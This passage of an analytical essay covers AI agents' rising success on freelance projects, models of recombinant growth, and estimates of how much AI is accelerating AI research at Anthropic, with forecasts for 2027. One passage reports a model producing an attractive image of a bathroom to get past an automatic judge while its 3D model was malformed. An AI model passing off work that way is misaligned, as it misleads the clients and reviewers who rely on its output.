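Over 13 months, the number of projects the best agent completed rose from about 6 of the 240 to about 99. If every project had 20 equally reliable steps, the reliability of each step would have risen from 83% to 96%. A moderate improvement in the parts could have produced the whole increase.

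But real projects don't seem to work quite like that. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. If long projects just had more steps where a model could make a mistake, models should have done worse on them. Often a model probably lacks one particular skill, such as transcribing music, and fails even a short project that requires it. Adding that skill might let it complete a whole group of projects.

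Better scaffolds account for part of the rise. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety was giving each agent up to 24 hours, a generous budget and a desktop with over 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The models also mattered a great deal. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.1 scores 17.9% and Fable 5.2 scores 41.3%, so most of the latest jump seems to have come with a new version of one general model.

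That model still needed the 30 programs. They included Blender for three-dimensional design, GIMP for images and Audacity for sound, which people have spent decades extending. A general model that can work a screen makes connectors redundant, but it makes old specialised software more useful, because it can operate programs that only trained people could use before. This looks like the strongest economic argument for growth by accumulation, since the pieces don't have to compete with a large model that can use them.

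The rise also affects whether using the agent saves money. Suppose a client tries it first on all 240 projects, at $150 each (the budget limit for Fable 5), and pays a professional $580 for every project it fails. The agent costs $36,000 in total. At a 15.8% success rate, it saves about $22,000 in professional fees, so the client loses money. At 41.3%, it saves about $57,000. The client breaks even at about 26%, so in this example an agent could improve tenfold from its 2025 level and still not save the client money.

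The client also has to know which projects succeeded. An automatic judge built by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a good-looking picture of a bathroom, although its 3D model was malformed. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice. If a person needs two and a half hours to check a 25-hour project, the speed-up is at most tenfold, however fast the agent works.

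### More parts, more combinations

Weak links are a reason to expect low returns until a system is nearly complete. The economist Martin Weitzman's 1998 theory of recombinant growth suggests that returns could rise much earlier. In his model, inventors create new ideas by combining pairs of old ones, and each successful idea can be used in further combinations.

The many pairs of modules that make a large system hard to check for conflicts can also lead to useful new modules. If 1% of the 4,950 pairs in a collection of 100 modules do so, developers get about 50 more modules. The resulting 150 modules form 6,225 untried pairs, which yield about 62 new modules, and the next round yields about 110. If developers could keep trying every new pair, growth would eventually become faster than exponential.

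Weitzman's own conclusion was that possible combinations soon stop being the scarce thing. Somebody has to develop and test them. If a team can test only 5,000 pairs a year, it gets about 50 useful modules a year whether it has 5,000 pairs to choose from or 5 million. The collection then grows by a fixed amount each year. The share of useful pairs may also fall once people have tried the obvious ones, and customers have only so much time and money for new products. (Whether AI can take over the testing belongs with the question of AI that improves AI.)

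A general model probably makes this kind of growth easier. The 30 programs on the freelance agent's desktop form 435 pairs, and the agent can move work between any two of them without needing a programmer to write a connector. People also seem to want new combinations, since OpenAI found that clients were combining tasks in new ways as AI use grew. That is evidence of new kinds of project, but it doesn't show that the number of useful combinations is growing in the way Weitzman described.

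### When partial skills beat a generalist

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a paper from Google DeepMind, work out when a team of agents with partial skills can outproduce a more capable generalist. Their introductory example has coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers, who score the reverse. A firm averages its members' skills in each subject and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages, which stays low if either is low:

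competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, the harmonic mean of the two scores. A writer with the reverse scores has the same competence. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both subjects, so its competence is 5. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence", since the team has an ability that none of its members has.

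Output also depends on the number of workers, *m*, and their average skill at coordination, *c*:

output per worker = competence × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. If *c* is below 1, the last factor shrinks as the firm grows, because people spend more of their time keeping track of one another. In the example, coders and writers have a *c* of 0.75. A generalist with the same *c* and a score of 3 at both subjects gives the following comparison:

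| Workers | Competence | Output per worker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One coder | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| One generalist | 3 | 6.1 |
| Six coders | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Six copies of the generalist | 3 | 8.3 |
| Three coders and three writers | 5 | 13.8 |

The generalist easily beats either specialist alone but loses to the mixed team. Adding copies of the generalist doesn't close the gap, because they all have the same weaknesses. To win at this size, the generalist would have to score above 5 in both subjects or be cheap enough to make up the difference. Someone who tested the agents individually would therefore build a firm around the generalist, even though the mixed team does better.

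This is encouraging for a system made of partial skills, but the average assumes that the coder can do all the coding and the writer all the writing, so it doesn't apply to Ngo's kind of task, where one mind has to handle all the parts together. The main model also has only one type of AI. Its specialists are people, whose numbers are fixed, whereas a developer could copy specialised AI models as freely as a generalist. Imas and colleagues present their results as consequences of the model's assumptions, not as forecasts.

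Coordination determines how large a team can usefully get. With this formula, the most productive size is 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1, which is 6 workers when *c* is 0.75, 34 when it is 0.95 and 174 when it is 0.99. When *c* is above 1, adding workers always raises output per worker. In a large enough market, a single AI firm would then take over almost all production, even if its agents were only moderately good at their tasks.

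Current agents seem to be well below that point. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which systems of several language models failed on 41% to 87% of tasks because agents misunderstood one another, lost information when they handed work over or failed to check results. They also cite a September 2026 interview in which OpenAI's Noam Brown attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents, as opposed to single agents' ability to work for a long time. Better coordination would also help copies of a general model, but it would help a collection of specialists more, because no specialist can finish the job alone.

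## What changes when AI writes the software that improves AI?

Staff at AI laboratories use the AI that their laboratories develop, so a better model can help build its successor. An agent's improvement at freelance animation need not have that effect. A laboratory's research software is probably the largest existing example of a growing system that helps to extend itself. It includes the code that filters training text, runs experiments, and trains and tests models, and it outlasts the models it produces.

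One turn of the loop might go like this:

1. A researcher suspects that the model learns too little from long documents and wants a better way to select them.
2. Agents write five versions of the selection code, train a small model on the output of each, and fix whatever crashes.
3. The researcher reads the results and decides which to believe.
4. The laboratory puts the best version into its next large training run, along with many other changes.
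5. The new model replaces the old one inside the agents, which then do the second step faster or with fewer mistakes.

The Darwin Gödel Machine ran a small version of this loop with a frozen model, but in a laboratory the weights improve too.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

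Anthropic also gives each new model the same test of speeding up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so this result doesn't mean that real training runs got 52 times faster. But it shows that Claude is now much better than people at improving a program when someone else has decided the goal and how to score it.

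Choosing the goal is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers was about to make a mistake, and asked models what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's next step 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was a good one, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So a model can often catch a researcher's mistakes, but it would also replace many good decisions with worse ones.

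### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A program can be longer without doing more, and people now write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Coding is also only part of research.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, tried to work out what the figure implies. (He was giving his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.) Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code. If they kept the same mix of work and coding became eight times as fast, everything would take 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 times as long, and they would produce only 1.8 times as much code. They actually produce eight times as much, so they must have changed how they work, perhaps by testing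 ten variants of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to try. Kwa uses a standard formula from economics that allows for this kind of substitution:

researcher speed-up = (growth in code)^(share of time spent on code)

With these numbers it gives a speed-up of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The speed-up is smaller if the new code is longer than it needs to be. In an earlier METR trial, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for similar tasks when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the real growth is 4.4-fold and the speed-up is about 2. Kwa also says that METR's own staff now produce barely useful code, such as code that redoes a project's whole statistical method for one sanity check. His central estimate of the speed-up is 2.5.

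Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure in a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, where the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and there are good reasons to distrust such polls. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, for its framing and for counting a missing answer as a "no". Programmers in METR's trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates, with low confidence, that the real speed-up was about 1.55 times.

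When researchers work faster, AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because research also uses computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress depends on labour with an exponent of 0.55 and computing power with an exponent of 0.45. Under this rule, a labour speed-up of 2.8 times makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress requires a labour speed-up of 3.5 times.

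The codebase could also become harder to extend as agents add large amounts of code. Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Agents also do some of the cleanup. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. Under Lehman's second law, a growing system needs this kind of upkeep, which now takes much less human work.

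### When each doubling comes sooner

AI could speed up research without making progress keep accelerating. For example, research could become three times as fast and then stay at that speed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen once AI could do all AI research, if the number of chips stayed the same.

The answer depends on *r*, the returns to software research. This is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of total research effort. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so effort per month doubles whenever efficiency does. But each doubling of efficiency also takes more effort than the last, by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), because researchers find the easy improvements first. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives:

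next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. If the first takes six months, the next ones go as follows:

| *r* | Each doubling time, relative to the last | Fifth doubling takes | First ten doublings take |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.8 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.0 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 months | 12.3 years |

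Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. With *r* at 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 55 months. Something would stop that, such as *r* falling as the remaining improvements get harder to find. The first doubling could also take much less than six months, because Forethought expects a laboratory with such AI to be able to run far more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers today.

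To estimate *r*, Forethought compares how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown, and concludes that *r* is probably above 1. That conclusion is quite sensitive to the data. Suppose research effort has doubled every year. Then *r* is 12 divided by the number of months in which efficiency doubled:

| Measure of efficiency | Doubling time | *r* |
| --- | --- | --- |
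| Training image-recognition systems, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 0.75 |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 8 months (range 5–14) | 1.5 (0.9–2.4) |
| Cost of running language models, since late 2021 | 3.6 months | 3.3 |

Forethought gives most weight to language models and settles on a six-month doubling time, which would make *r* equal to 2 in this example. The last row includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, so it overstates the gains from software. But all these measures leave out most new abilities, which Forethought thinks may matter more than efficiency.

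A bigger problem is that past researchers had more chips every year, so counting only people credits them with progress that also needed the extra computing power. The transformer makes this problem worse because its advantage grew as laboratories trained larger models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, gains of that kind would mostly stop too. The historical *r* may therefore be too high for the case Forethought is asking about.

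### Chips and training time

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose research effort depends equally on labour and on experiments, and the laboratory can't run any more experiments than before. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises effort by only √2, and the formula becomes:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/*r* − 1/2)

With *r* at 1.2, each doubling now takes 26% longer than the last, and *r* would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate.

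Forethought replies that better algorithms also let experiments run with less computing power. If a test that needed 1,000 chips now needs 500, the same chips can run twice as many tests, and the original formula applies again. This argument works for ideas that researchers can test on a small model, but less well for changes whose benefit appears only at large scale, since finding those requires experiments close to the size of the largest models.

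Training time is the other limit. If a large run takes three months, a laboratory can produce at most four generations of models a year, however quickly its AI researchers think. Better algorithms could shorten the run to six weeks, but only if the laboratory doesn't use the gain to train a larger model. Changes to the scaffold can be deployed the same day, so some progress wouldn't have to wait for training. Forethought concludes that these limits would slow progress but might not stop it from accelerating.

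### Work without a score

Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, doubts that research will speed up this much. He wrote Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* in response to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. He mainly argues that automation suits the parts of research with a clear score, such as lowering a model's loss or getting more out of a chip. Much of the rest involves looking through data, building intuition and taking risks on hunches.

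Lambert gives an example from Tülu 3, an open model he helped to build. His team added a small set of AI-written examples to teach the model to follow instructions, and it also got better at mathematics and reasoning. Nobody had been aiming for that, so an agent improving an instruction-following score would have had no reason to look for it. He also thinks that small improvements in a score don't lead anyone to attempt something like GPT-3 or o1. And because chips are scarce, he expects companies to use them for customers and for fairly safe improvements instead of letting AI researchers use them freely.

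A commenter who thinks a software explosion is likely replied that *AI 2027* already allows for most of this. In the scenario, perfect AI programmers speed up progress only fivefold. The larger gains come later, from AI that is better than people at all of AI research, including the messy parts. That is a fair reply, but the disagreement is then about how long it will take to get from the first kind of AI to the second. The commenter put the scenario's figure at about five years of unaided human work, and Lambert presumably thinks it would take much longer.

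Part of Lambert's essay is out of date. He asked why AI hadn't made discoveries despite knowing so much, and models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. But mathematics has proof checkers, so those results are weak evidence of what models can do in work that has no score.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Lambert also predicted no obvious acceleration. In August 2026 METR, which took no payment, sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

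METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Ramez Naam's analysis suggests that Anthropic may also have been catching up with OpenAI, which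 would make it improve faster than the field as a whole.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes helped start it in late 2025. Reasoning models, an obvious rival explanation, can't easily account for a doubling since METR's baseline period, because they arrived during that period. Epoch AI credits them with an earlier acceleration on three of the four measures it studied.

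METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't check METR's reasons, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR says that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. METR was allowed to say when Anthropic had redacted something, and it was willing to criticise the company. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was not yet speeding up research "by a factor of 2". In the private version, it called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated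 a factor of 1.97 from one indicator.

If AI really has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than that. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses METR's result to estimate how much more. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms, so the algorithms must be improving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use them up more quickly, which raises the estimate to about 10 times.

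| Estimate for researchers at Anthropic | Period | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redwood Research's guess | Spring 2026 | 1.55× |
| Kwa's estimate from lines of code | April–June 2026 | 2.5× |
| Poll of research staff | March 2026 | 4× |
| Cotra's calculation from METR's result | Autumn 2026 | about 10× |
| Informal staff reports cited by Cotra | Autumn 2026 | about 12× |

The spring and autumn figures could both be right if the models improved a lot in between. But Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can't be evidence that AI did. If the true acceleration is 1.4, or much of it has other causes, her calculation would give a far smaller speed-up.

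### Longer tasks and poor judgement

METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. By Anthropic's account, time horizons have been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks two years later. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, near the top of what METR could measure with its existing tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measure in November with much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

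The same update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good test is a large part of AI research, so this supports Lambert's view of which work would be hardest to automate.

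Real work inside AI labs also seems to be harder than the benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's.

### Forecasts for 2027

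METR's estimate surprised the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who wrote *AI 2027*. In August, their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported only slightly shorter forecasts than before and somewhat more confidence in them. In November, they calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by then.

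These forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather do its research with only the AI than with only the best human team in the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, who previously expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would easily count as AGI.

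They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| August model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
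| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these methods rely on data from one company. Keeping only the matching runs is also a risky way to repair a model, because runs that were that far off in August may match in November for the wrong reasons. When Lifland and colleagues also required a slower pace in May, the forecast moved later. They say they reached no strong conclusions about why the model had failed. The forecast changed this much in three months, so it could change again. But the change was based on evidence of progress that has already happened, and the simple extrapolations don't assume that AI will speed up research any further.

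### If software also has the ideas

None of these forecasts depends on a sudden leap. Forethought says its explosion could come from business-as-usual improvements feeding back into themselves. The 72 improvements of 10% that multiply to a 1,000-fold gain would take six years at one a month, but less than a year and a half at one a week. So someone who expects AGI to come from many small additions has no particular reason to expect it to come slowly.

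Making small improvements faster wouldn't be enough to reach AGI if a large idea is missing. Anthropic argues that ideas like the transformer arrive years apart. In between, it says, people mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and Claude now does this kind of work well. Anthropic accepts that today's methods may never give a model good research judgement and that getting further might require replacing the transformer.

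The contrast between accumulation and breakthrough partly assumes that only people have big ideas. An Anthropic experiment is a good example of AI having useful ideas, though not yet large ones. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of getting a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

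If agents can find large ideas by trying enough small ones, the growing system can produce a missing breakthrough itself. If such ideas arrive in proportion to the amount of research, doubling the pace of research would halve the wait for one, from seven years, as between the transformer and reasoning models, to three and a half. But if Pachocki is right that they come from working at ever larger scale, the wait depends more on chips, and faster programming would shorten it much less.

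A laboratory could test this by training a model only on text from before June 2017, when the transformer paper came out, and asking a group of agents to improve on the LSTM. If Gundlach and colleagues' curves are right, the transformer's advantage was already about sixfold in small experiments, so agents that tried it would need little compute to recognise the advantage. The test would show whether they tried it at all or used the whole budget to make a slightly better LSTM.
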